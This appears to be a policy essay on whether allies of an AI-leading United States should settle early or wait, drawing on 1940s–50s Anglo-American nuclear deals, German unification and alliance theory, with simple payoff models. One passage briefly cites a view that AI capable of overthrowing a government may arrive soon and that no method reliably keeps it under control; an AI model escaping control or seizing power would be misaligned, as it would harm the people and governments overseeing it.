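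Congress changed the law in the summer of 1958. Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the committee's version satisfactory, though not quite what the government had wanted. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. American scientists soon gave British colleagues details of working weapons, and Britain later built its own version of one of them.

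A month earlier, Macmillan and Eisenhower had also agreed on how they would consult each other before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces carrying American warheads. The article *A matter of joint decision* describes this arrangement, which later leaders repeatedly renewed. The arrangement was narrower than the wartime right of consent, which had covered any use of the bomb against a third country.

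The 1958 agreement has lasted, and in 2024 the two governments moved to keep it in force indefinitely. But *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) points out that cooperation under it has varied a good deal. Between 1965 and the early 1970s, for example, American presidents authorised no new kinds of exchange. Britain has also grown more dependent, because it leases its nuclear missiles from the United States.

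### Why the Americans stopped, and why they started again

According to the theory, the United States broke its word because it no longer needed Britain enough to keep it. The timing fits this quite well. American officials became generous in wartime, reopened talks in 1947 when they were short of uranium, and lost interest once they had it. Brown notes that the United States had already got what it wanted from the modus vivendi when Britain asked for complete collaboration after the first Soviet test in 1949. But the United States also began basing bombers in Britain in 1948, and Britain doesn't seem to have gained any atomic secrets in return, so need alone can't explain everything.

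Another explanation is that Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing that it broke a promise. This ignorance probably mattered in 1946 and may have made the break more complete. But Truman was already retreating before the Act became law, when he rejected Attlee's reading of "full and effective cooperation." And when Vandenberg and Hickenlooper later learned of the promise, they wanted to cancel it.

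Spy scandals had a clearer effect on timing than on the outcome. The Canadian case helped those in Congress who wanted secrecy. In February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a leading physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy, which ended what Brown considers a small remaining chance of a joint programme. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington, defected in 1951. But the Americans had already been refusing most British requests for nearly four years when Fuchs was exposed.

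Roosevelt's death removed the one American who had made the Hyde Park promise and knew its terms. A friendlier later president was not enough to restore it. Eisenhower thought the 1946 Act treated allies unreasonably and, in the *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, recalled that he had long favoured closer ties. But the two countries did not sign the 1958 agreement until more than five years into his presidency, partly because Lewis Strauss, his atomic adviser, was much less willing to share.

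Sputnik explains the speed of the change better than anything else. The Spectator (1957) reported from the United States that the satellite had been humbling, and that only the most foolish members of Congress still worried about losing secrets. But the change had begun earlier in 1957, and Sputnik doesn't explain why Britain got so much more than other allies. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Dulles telling Eisenhower that the British wanted to stress their special relationship, while the United States needed to show interest in all its allies.

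The new law explains much of why Britain regained access. It allowed the president to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons, and in 1958 only Britain qualified. Britain had spent over a decade developing what it had wanted the Americans to share. So the Americans' need for help and Britain's ability to build weapons without American help both contributed.

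### Monetary union and German unification

Before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, West Germany already dominated European monetary policy. France and several other countries kept their currencies close to the Deutsche Mark, so they largely had to follow the interest rates that the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, set for German conditions. France had no vote on those rates. Unification would raise Germany's population from about 62 million to almost 80 million, compared with 57 million in France. Germany might then have even less reason to take French views into account.

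The French president, François Mitterrand, wanted a European central bank in which France would have a say. The German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, supported the idea in principle but was in no hurry. On 27 November Kohl wrote to Mitterrand suggesting that governments wait until December 1990 to decide whether to call a conference on monetary union. The next day Kohl announced a ten-point plan for German unity without consulting France.

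At the Strasbourg summit on 8 and 9 December, Kohl accepted that the conference would open before the end of 1990, just after the German elections. The leaders there also endorsed the German people's right to regain unity through free self-determination. A few days later, Kohl told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that he had agreed to monetary union even though it was against German interests, because Germany needed friends.

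Scholars disagree about whether this was a trade. In *The Maastricht Treaty as High Politics* (1995), Michael Baun treats the treaty that created the currency as largely a political response to unification. Kohl's change of position on the date and his remark to Baker support this view. But the remark is not conclusive, because Kohl had an obvious reason to tell an anxious ally how much Germany was sacrificing.

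Andrew Moravcsik, in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), puts much more weight on economic interests that existed before the Wall fell. A good deal of evidence supports this view. The French finance minister and the German foreign minister both proposed a common monetary policy early in 1988. A committee under Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, published a detailed plan in April 1989, and in June governments agreed to begin its first stage in July 1990. Germany also continued with the project after it unified in October 1990, even though France could no longer delay unification.

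Frédéric Bozo's *Mitterrand, the End of the Cold War, and German Unification* (2009) is closer to the middle. Bozo rejects the claim that Mitterrand tried to block unification and gave way in exchange for the single currency, but thinks unification made a project already under way more urgent. This reading seems the most convincing. Without unification, Germany might have kept postponing the conference on monetary union, and a later chancellor might have cared less about it. France probably got a date and a firmer commitment from the bargain, rather than the currency itself.

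The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, set 1 January 1999 as the latest date for qualifying countries to start the single currency. Its terms were largely German, with an independent central bank whose main task was to keep prices stable, limits on government deficits and debt, and a ban on bailing out other members. The Delors committee had already accepted an independent bank before the Wall fell, so Germany did not impose that term after the power shift. France still gained, because when the new bank took over in 1999, the governor of the French central bank had one vote on its 17-member council, the same as the president of the Bundesbank.

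### The Two Plus Four Treaty

In 1990, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States still held legal rights over Germany from 1945. They and the two German states settled the military side of unification in the Two Plus Four Treaty, signed on 12 September, three weeks before unification. Germany accepted its existing border with Poland, as Mitterrand had insisted, and renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also promised to reduce its armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years. At the time, West Germany alone had almost half a million troops. In return, the four powers gave up their rights.

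Germany has kept these promises, but they were easier to keep than they seem. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and it later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With the Soviet threat gone, Germany had little use for a large army, and its forces later fell to fewer than 200,000. So we can't tell from the treaty whether the limits would have restrained Germany if it had wanted to exceed them.

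The troop limit was also mainly a concession to the Soviet Union, whose leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had agreed on the figure with Kohl in July. The Soviet Union was declining much faster than France and had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in East Germany. It also received money as part of the deal, including 12 billion marks to help bring the soldiers home and house them.

France could not have gained much by refusing to sign. It might have delayed Germany's full sovereignty, but Washington supported Kohl, and the East German state was collapsing. Margaret Thatcher disliked the speed of unification and discussed it with Mitterrand, but they never agreed on how to slow it down. France's rights were most useful because they let it take part in the negotiations over the terms.

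### What made the difference

| Bargain | What the weaker ally held after signing | What it had to trust the stronger one to do | Who could enforce it | The weaker ally's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec and Hyde Park, 1943–44 | Places for its scientists in the project | Share information after the war and ask for consent | Nobody | A bomb it couldn't build in wartime |
| Modus vivendi, 1948 | Enough uranium for current needs | Share information that American law allowed | A joint committee with no power over Congress | Keeping its uranium and risking American support |
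| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | Weapon designs, once delivered | Keep sharing new designs and materials | Nobody, though Congress had changed the law | Continuing with its own tested weapons |
| Monetary union, 1989–92 | A date, then a treaty | Give up the mark by 1999 | European partners and institutions, to some extent | Following German interest rates |
| Two Plus Four, 1990 | A recognised German–Polish border | Limit troops and weapons | The other signatories, mostly through political pressure | Delaying German sovereignty |

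The German promise on monetary union fits poorly with the advice to insist on concessions in advance. Germany made almost all of its concessions after the power shift, yet it still kept its promise in full. One explanation is that there was hardly a commitment problem to solve, because Germany was never much tempted to break its word. A single currency protected its exporters from sudden rises in the mark, and the terms suited the Bundesbank's ideas about inflation.

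The form of the promise probably helped too. The Maastricht Treaty set a date for monetary union and parliaments ratified it in public, so Germany would have had to break it openly in front of eleven partners with whom it did a large part of its trade. Kohl also stayed in office until 1998. But Germany could still break the commitment, and in 1993 its Constitutional Court left room for the country to withdraw if the union failed to provide stable money.

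Roosevelt's promise had none of this protection. Britain couldn't appeal to Congress or the American public over an agreement they didn't know about, and Roosevelt died within seven months of making it. Keeping the promise would also have meant giving away something many Americans regarded as the basis of their security. The 1958 agreement lasted longer partly because Congress had changed the law to permit it.

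For allies negotiating about AI, a private assurance from a president has the same weaknesses as the Hyde Park note. The technology memoranda that Britain, Japan and South Korea signed in 2025 are at least public, but Congress didn't enact them, and they don't bind a later president, just as Roosevelt's initials on the note didn't bind Truman. An ally might get more from a short clause in an American statute than from a generous memorandum, especially if the clause limits the government's power to cut off customers in allied countries. Congress could still repeal the clause, but only deliberately.

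### How far the comparison goes

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. The German promise was public, roughly in Germany's own interest, and part of a dense network of European institutions, while the wartime American promise was secret, burdensome to keep, and outside any such network. The comparison doesn't show how a public but burdensome promise would have fared. Both cases are also famous, and friendships in which nobody bargained have left fewer documents. A less friendly example, such as American pressure on Japan over semiconductors in the 1980s, might suggest different lessons.

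Both leaders also rose less than people had feared. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years, and the cost of rebuilding East Germany held the German economy back for much of the 1990s. Neither leader came close to a decisive advantage, so we don't know whether a leader that had one would keep its promises.

The atomic case resembles AI more closely, because access to a powerful technology was at stake, but private firms own AI and want to sell it. No American company was losing foreign customers because of the McMahon Act in the 1940s and 1950s, so Attlee had no equivalent of the AI firms that may now lobby against a cut-off.

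Delay hurts today's allies more than it hurt Britain, however. Britain spent over a decade building its own nuclear weapons, and they were still useful when they were finished because a bomb doesn't need to be as good as the enemy's to deter an attack. An ally that took as long to build its own AI for cyber defence might have a system that attackers could easily defeat. The weapon designs that Britain received in 1958 also stayed useful for many years, while a model delivered today may be well behind the best within months.

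## Should an ally settle early or wait?

Britain turned down a joint atomic project in 1941 and had much less to offer when it accepted one two years later. With hindsight, it waited too long, but nobody in London knew in 1941 how fast the American programme would grow. Allies bargaining over AI also have to decide whether to settle early or wait without knowing how fast the leader will advance.

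Allies are uncertain about how fast AI will advance, how large the frontier premium will be, whether a decisive advantage is possible, and what the leader intends. These questions need separate arguments, but people often treat them as one. For example, someone who expects very fast progress may assume, without arguing for either step, that the United States will dominate everyone else and that its allies should therefore accept whatever deal they can get.

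### When settling beats waiting

Suppose an ally can sign a deal now that is worth 20. If no power shift follows, the leader honours it. If a shift follows, the leader honours the deal with probability h, and the ally gets nothing if the leader breaks it. An ally that waits keeps its bargaining chips, and gets 28 if there is no shift but only 5 if there is.

Let q be the chance of a shift. Settling is worth 20(1 − q) + 20hq on average, and waiting is worth 28(1 − q) + 5q. Settling is therefore better when

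q > 8/(20h + 3).

If the leader is certain to keep its word, the ally should settle once the chance of a shift exceeds 35%. If the leader is only 50% likely to keep its word, the threshold rises to 62%. If that likelihood is 25% or less, the ally should never settle, even if the shift is certain, because a 25% chance of getting 20 is worth no more than the 5 it would get by waiting.

The threshold also depends on how much the leader pays in advance, in a form that the ally can keep.

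| Terms of the deal | h = 1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything promised for later | 35% | 62% | Never settle |
| Half paid up front | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Everything paid up front | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Urgency alone is therefore not a good reason to settle. If h is one quarter and the leader offers only promises, the ally should refuse even if new evidence raises its estimated chance of a shift from 40% to 90%. But the same evidence would be a good reason to accept an offer with half the payment up front, so a worried ally should push for better terms before it signs.

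Waiting can also be the more cautious choice. When h is one half and the chance of a shift is 62%, signing and waiting are worth about the same on average. But an ally that signs has a 31% chance of ending up with nothing, while one that waits gets at least 5.

### How soon a shift might come

Forecasts of AI progress now differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict some of the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate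 that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

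*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. The panel forecast when a commercial system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave 2047.

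These groups were asked about different milestones, so they disagree somewhat less than their dates suggest. The panel's dates also look too late. Its members expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model that managed just over three hours. The AI Futures Project was surprised too. Less than three months before its November update, even its most aggressive forecasting model put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it now seems to be at less than 4%.

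Forecasts can change faster than governments negotiate. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes going, also within three months, from expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade to expecting it by 2030. An ally would be unwise to sign an irreversible agreement because of the latest forecast, or to assume that it has until 2040.

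If the leader in the example is reliable, the ally's choice depends on whether it accepts Erdil's or Kokotajlo's forecast. If we treat the arrival of expert-beating AI before 2029 as the power shift, Erdil's 20% estimate is below the 35% threshold and Kokotajlo's is above it. But if h is one quarter and the leader pays nothing in advance, both should advise the ally to wait.

But AI could become extremely capable without weakening the allies' position. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will outperform experts, and a 60% chance that, if it does, the United States will keep enough of a lead to weaken the ally's bargaining position. The chance of a power shift is then only 30%, so the ally should wait even if it trusts the leader completely.

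### Whether the lead would last

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes two possible futures. In one, a few companies build a runaway lead, which could make American AI central to the world economy and international security. In the other, open models stay competitive and remain useful for most purposes. Even in the first future, an ally that needs AI mainly for routine work would lose less by waiting than one that needs it for cyber defence.

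Theft could also shorten an American lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets (interview summarised in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A Chinese theft wouldn't give a Japanese or Dutch company access to anything, but it would keep the race close, so the United States would continue to need its allies' help.

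Whether one state could gain a decisive advantage is a harder question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the arguments. A superintelligent system might find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon doubts both because countermeasures could thwart them. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Sceptics of very rapid change add that people would still have to buy, build and integrate whatever the AI invented.

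Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Such AI may be powerful enough for a decisive advantage, but the American government would gain that advantage only if it could direct the AI. Christiano also doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

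This dispute matters less to allies than to China. The ally in the example can end up with 5 even if no one gains a decisive advantage, because the leader only has to find other suppliers. A decisive advantage mainly reduces h, because a leader that dominates everyone can break promises with little to fear. The more likely an ally thinks such an advantage is, the less it should give up in exchange for promises about the years that follow, and the more it should want in advance.

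### What the leader wants

An ally can't observe h directly, but it can consider what the leader would gain by keeping its word. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* distinguishes strategies aimed at military victory, economic dominance, or a sphere of influence. A leader that mainly wants military superiority has little reason to share its best systems. One that wants export revenue will probably keep selling, though perhaps at high prices. A leader building a sphere of influence may offer access in exchange for exclusive deals on an ally's resources or factories.

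American policy in 2026 contains some of each. The June order put security ahead of sales. The draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" fits the attempt to build a sphere of influence. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that parts of the administration think winning the AI race means selling American AI as widely as possible.

The chance h that the leader keeps its word may therefore depend on the product. Suppose an ally puts h at 0.8 for ordinary business models and 0.2 for the strongest cyber models, and the example's payoffs apply to both. The ally should settle over the business models if the chance of a shift is above 42%, but refuse any deal over the cyber models that consists only of promises.

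History gives some grounds for hope. Joshua Shifrinson finds in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* that rising powers may help even a declining rival if doing so serves their strategy, according to Larson's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*. The United States has a similar reason to keep its allies strong while it competes with China, but that reason would weaken if the United States won.

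### Shifts that the leader chooses

So far we have assumed that the power shift simply happens. Debs and Monteiro argue that large, rapid shifts are usually a state's choice, and that the threat of attack deters a state from pursuing one when others can see its weapons programme. Their *Known Unknowns* (2014) also models what happens when others can't be sure of seeing it.

If an arms programme might stay hidden, a state is tempted to finish it in secret. Its opponent knows this and may attack without proof, even when the state isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 American invasion of Iraq this way.

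They also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that isn't arming. Effective attacks discourage states from arming but also make an opponent willing to attack on weaker suspicion.

Only part of the AI shift is a choice in this sense. American companies would be trying to build better models even if the government had no plans for its allies. But Washington chooses whether to fund a second source of memory chips, and it can restrict what foreigners buy. A memory plant takes years to build and is much harder to hide than an unreleased model.

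Suppose an ally thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is preparing to do without it, but has seen no sign of this. If the ally would notice such preparations only 20% of the time, the lack of evidence lowers its estimate to 44%. That is still above the 35% threshold for a reliable leader, so it settles. If it would notice them 60% of the time, its estimate falls to 29%, and it waits. When the leader isn't preparing anything, the poorly informed ally has settled for 20 when it could have had 28 by waiting.

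Better information may help an ally more than a slightly better offer would. METR spent three months inside Anthropic before publishing its estimate of how fast the company's research was moving. An ally could ask for similar access for its own experts, before negotiating a deal or as part of one. A leader with nothing to hide would also gain, because its allies would have less reason to break away out of mistaken fear.

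### Why declining states usually wait

States in decline more often cooperate with the rising power than fight it. Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) explains this by how far ahead leaders look. A declining state faces a "now-or-later dilemma" in which it can resist a possible threat today or wait, though resisting may be harder later. Leaders tend to wait, particularly when they don't know how strong the other state will become or what it will want, and when they can benefit from cooperation in the meantime.

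The rising state often has reasons to wait too. According to Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, cooperation works best when the rising power is patient and the established power focuses on the short term. A rising power that hides its strength gives others less reason to think about the long term. Once it becomes assertive, they start to compete with it.

Edelstein's cases include Germany in the late nineteenth century, the United States around 1900 and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. In a short account of the book, Edelstein (2017) writes that Britain could have tried to constrain Germany in the 1920s, while Germany was weak, but was more concerned with its immediate economic problems. Germany had to decide whether to press its claims at once or later. As a result, the two recent enemies cooperated more than one might expect.

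Edelstein's *The Persistence of Great Power Politics* applies the argument to China. For decades, the United States was busy with more immediate threats while China waited for its power to grow, so both gained from trade. Relations worsened when China grew more assertive in the South China Sea and Americans began to worry about its long-term aims.

This fits the bargaining model, in which short-sighted governments have little reason to fight over the future. Suppose a shift is certain in six years, but the ally's government looks only five years ahead. It will act as if q were zero, so waiting looks better, 28 to 20. Governments often wait, but that doesn't show that waiting is wise, and Edelstein says declining states may come to regret it.

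The theory is also hard to test. In his Modern War Institute review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Albert Wolf objects that the book doesn't explain how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without such a measure, it is easy to conclude afterward that a government that cooperated must have been thinking about the short term.

The United States is a different kind of rising power, because its companies publicly predict how strong their systems will become. The June order was also very assertive, which on Edelstein's account should have made allies think harder about the long term and cooperate less. Leaders did talk that way, but the European Union joined Pax Silica the same month. It may still have been thinking mainly about the next year or two, or it may have seen no better alternative.

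### Deals before anyone knows who will win

Some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

In the essay's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Suppose each side cares about the logarithm of what it has, so that going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 10,000. Each would then accept a guaranteed 100 instead of the gamble. An agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

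The gains from such a deal shrink as one side pulls ahead. Both would still accept an equal split unless one side's chance of winning was above about 92%, in which case the favourite would insist on a larger share.

A middle power has almost no chance of winning by itself, but it may be able to affect who wins. Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of winning, and an ally's supplies would raise this to 60%. Even if the United States valued every unit of its winnings equally, it would give up to a sixth of them in return for the supplies. If it valued them logarithmically, as in Forethought's example, it would give up more than three-quarters. Once the leader is sure to win, it has no reason to give up anything for the same help. An ally should therefore ask for the most when the race is close and its contribution could decide the result.

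But the leader would have to pay after it had won, so the commitment problem arises again. Forethought is still "more hopeful than not" that such a deal could be enforced, perhaps with the help of AI systems that bind both sides. Until such systems exist, an ally would do better to accept a much smaller payment in advance than a promise of a large share after the leader wins.

Even an enforceable deal could be a mistake if the parties sign it before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought mentions Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for almost nothing, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government that sells a chip-equipment firm to close a budget gap could make the same mistake.

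The essay suggests several safeguards, mostly for private deals. One is to limit how much of their future resources people can commit, such as to 10%. An ally could similarly commit one supply for five years and keep the others out of the deal. Another safeguard is to let an agreed AI system cancel a deal later if the terms were clearly foolish when the deal was made. This is riskier for an ally, because a much stronger leader might use the clause to escape its own obligations.

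States could also negotiate in stages. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side has become much stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will favor that side. Both sides may also race to improve their position before the old terms run out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates. Some of the preparation they recommend doesn't require such an agreement. For example, governments can make sure that data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries, which would help allies even if nobody ever agreed on how to share power.

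### Moves that work in several futures

An ally can also look for policies that don't depend on a correct forecast. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

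Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The leading companies prevent others from copying their models, the United States keeps its advantage in chips, and its lead over China grows quickly. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems. Some allied governments may negotiate access for their agencies, but the public gets much less. The example's low payoff of 5 for an ally that waited seems realistic here.

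If progress is slower but the premium is still large, the leader can ration access, but an ally has more time to bargain over its place in the queue. If progress is fast and the premium small, everyone can get powerful AI cheaply, so a country shouldn't give up much for privileged access. Its main problem is changing its economy quickly enough. If progress is slow and the premium small, an ally loses little by waiting, and the countries that use AI well gain the most.

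Speed and premium aren't independent. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that if progress comes from using ever more computing power, it may be fast and also favour the country with the most chips. Chokepoint World may therefore be more likely than if the two varied separately.

They conclude that control over a chokepoint helps in almost every scenario, and most where AI threatens middle powers most. The settle-or-wait example shows why. In the table, the whole deal is promised for later, and the only thing that changes is what the ally would get if it waited and the shift came.

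| What a waiting ally gets after a shift | Threshold if h = 1 | If h = 0.5 | If h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| 5 | 35% | 62% | Never settle |
| 15 | 62% | Never settle | Never settle |

An ally whose chokepoint would survive the shift in power can turn down weak promises because it would still have leverage later, but an ally that would lose all its leverage may be right to accept a promise it only partly believes.

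When the right policy is unclear, Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend keeping options open, gathering information and guarding against the most dangerous futures, but they don't recommend putting off all action until it becomes clear. Taiwan would be worse off today if it hadn't invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and a chokepoint may take as long to build as Taiwan's chip industry did. An ally can reasonably delay signing a deal while it invests quickly in its own bargaining position.

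### Recognising the shift too late

All of this assumes that governments are paying attention. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is moving. The Biden administration's rules on AI chip exports sorted countries into three tiers, which could have limited the plans of India and much of the European Union, but Leicht found almost no reaction from the leaders of the affected governments. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, recognized the stakes and used its money and energy supplies to negotiate better terms.

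Leicht expects governments that recognize the problem late to react abruptly. They might accept Chinese AI infrastructure on terms that leave them dependent for decades, as some countries did with Chinese loans for roads and ports. They might try to slow AI down, for example by restricting exports of chip-making machines. Or their economies might decline so quickly that they couldn't afford to support people who had lost their jobs. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns of a scramble for access "at the eleventh hour", when a country would have to accept almost any terms.

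In the example, an unaware government that puts the chance of a shift at 5% will turn down even a fully reliable offer. When it later raises its estimate to 80%, the offer may be gone. This differs from the delay Edelstein describes, in which leaders see a possible threat and decide to deal with it later.

Warning helps only a government that is ready to act on it. Suppose an ally that waits has an even chance of recognising the shift in time to make a late deal worth 12, paid in advance. Waiting is then worth 8.5 if the shift comes, instead of 5. When h is one quarter and the leader offers half the payment up front, this raises the threshold for settling early from 52% to 67%. A government that can follow AI closely and negotiate quickly can therefore reasonably wait longer than one that can't.

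Leicht doubted that any single event would alert middle powers to the problem, because their position would worsen only slightly each month. The June 2026 cut-off was a larger shock than this gradual decline, and Canada and the G7 responded within days. But most access returned within three weeks, so the lesson may not last.

The awareness gap is also bad for the United States, because allies that don't expect to need its AI won't make lasting concessions to get it. Leicht compares this to selling Nvidia shares in 2015, when there were plenty of buyers but few who would pay for future growth. Leicht wants American security and foreign-policy officials to tell allied governments what they know about AI, since many European policymakers say visits from AI company executives only made them suspect a sales pitch.

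## When do allies hedge, balance or bandwagon?

An ally that can't get a binding promise from the leader still has to decide how closely to align with it. Scholars of alliances distinguish three main responses to a stronger state. A state balances when it builds up its own strength, or a coalition's, to offset the stronger state's power. It bandwagons when it sides with the stronger state, for safety or for a share of the gains. It hedges when it cooperates with the stronger state but spends resources to keep alternatives open.

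### Fear and profit

Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, studied the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states were more likely to unite against a threat than to side with it. In Walt's theory, a state is threatening if it is powerful, close, well equipped to attack and apparently aggressive. Part of the reasoning amounts to the commitment problem, because a state that allies with the dominant power has to trust in "its continued benevolence" (*Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, 1985). Walt expects more bandwagoning from weak states, from states without credible allies, and in wars that are nearly over.

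The United States is powerful, but most of its allies are far away and haven't usually thought of it as aggressive, so the theory predicts little balancing against it. Canada is an exception, because it shares a border with the United States and President Trump talked in 2025 of making it the 51st state. AI could make the other allies more nervous too, since distance offers little protection against a cyberattack.

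*Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* examines how second-tier powers, including American allies, used the United Nations and NATO to resist American plans over Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2002–03. The United States went to war both times, so joint statements about AI probably won't restrain it much either.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt had looked only at states facing a serious threat. Such states mainly want to keep what they have, so it isn't surprising that most of them balance. Other states join the stronger side to gain something. Italy declared war on France in 1940, and the Soviet Union on Japan in 1945, largely for a share of the spoils.

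An ally that joins an American AI programme to gain access and investment is bandwagoning in Schweller's sense, even if it has nothing to fear from Washington. But it may also be balancing against China. Japan arguably did both when it joined Pax Silica, so the label depends on whether we are describing its relationship with the United States or with China.

According to Schweller, Walt found that aid alone has relatively little effect on whom states side with. Cheap access to American AI may likewise do less to keep Japan and South Korea allied with the United States than their fear of China does.

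### The price of joining the stronger side

Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) includes a model in which two states are in conflict and a third must join one of them or stand aside. Joining the stronger state makes victory more likely than joining the weaker one, but it leaves the third state with a partner better able to dominate it afterwards.

In a simple example of this trade-off, the stronger state has a strength of 5, the weaker one 3 and the third state 2, assuming that strengths add up and the winners divide the prize in proportion to them. If the third state joins the stronger side, it has a 70% chance of winning two-sevenths of the prize, which is worth 20% of the prize on average. If it joins the weaker side, it has a 50% chance of winning two-fifths, which is also worth 20%.

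So the choice depends on what the example leaves out, such as whether partners achieve more together than apart. Powell found no general tendency to balance, and states in the model often stand aside or join the stronger side. For allies of an AI leader, how the winners divide the prize matters most. If the stronger partner will keep 90% of the prize whatever it promised, joining it is worth only 7% of the prize.

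Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that allies have about their partners. One is abandonment, in which a partner withdraws its support when the ally needs it, and the other is entrapment, in which a partner drags the ally into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Moving closer to the partner makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely. An obviously dependent ally also has less influence, because its partner knows it won't leave.

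The June cut-off was a mild case of abandonment. Entrapment in AI might mean losing Chinese customers or facing Chinese retaliation because of restrictions that Washington wanted. An ally that promised to avoid all "duplicative initiatives" would make entrapment more likely and gain little protection from another cut-off, because the June order applied to foreigners regardless of what their governments had signed.

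### What counts as hedging

Most research on hedging is about Southeast Asian states caught between the United States and China. Kuik's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* defines hedging as seeking insurance when stakes and uncertainty are both high. A hedging state avoids taking sides, spreads its economic and security ties widely, and takes steps that offset one another, such as deferring to a great power on one issue and defying it on another. By this definition, Malaysia and Vietnam hedge, while Australia balances against China.

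Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging*, think scholars use the term "hedging" far too freely. They reserve it for signals that leave the great powers unsure how far a state shares their security interests. Trading with China while buying American weapons doesn't count if it involves no difficult choice about security. By that standard, hedging is much rarer than people believe, and US treaty allies mostly don't do it.

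Others doubt that hedging is a policy at all. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, cite one study that describes it as little more than prudent diplomacy and another that attributes it to disagreements between government departments. They defend the concept but limit it to responses to risks, and class responses to threats as balancing. They argue that the term becomes useless if it covers every mixture of cooperation and caution.

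Japan, Britain and the Netherlands are openly aligned, so neither Kuik nor Lim and Cooper would call them hedgers. They face a different risk, that their own partner will become unreliable. They can insure against it without being neutral, much as a firm can find a second supplier without quarrelling with the first. Lim and Cooper's requirement that hedging involve a real sacrifice is still worth keeping. A government meets it by paying for a worse model that nobody else can switch off, but not by having a minister call for "AI sovereignty".

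### What the theory predicts

An ally's choice depends on how large and fast the power shift will be, whether the leader's promises are credible, how good the ally's outside option is, how much it must give up to keep that option open, and whether other allies join in.

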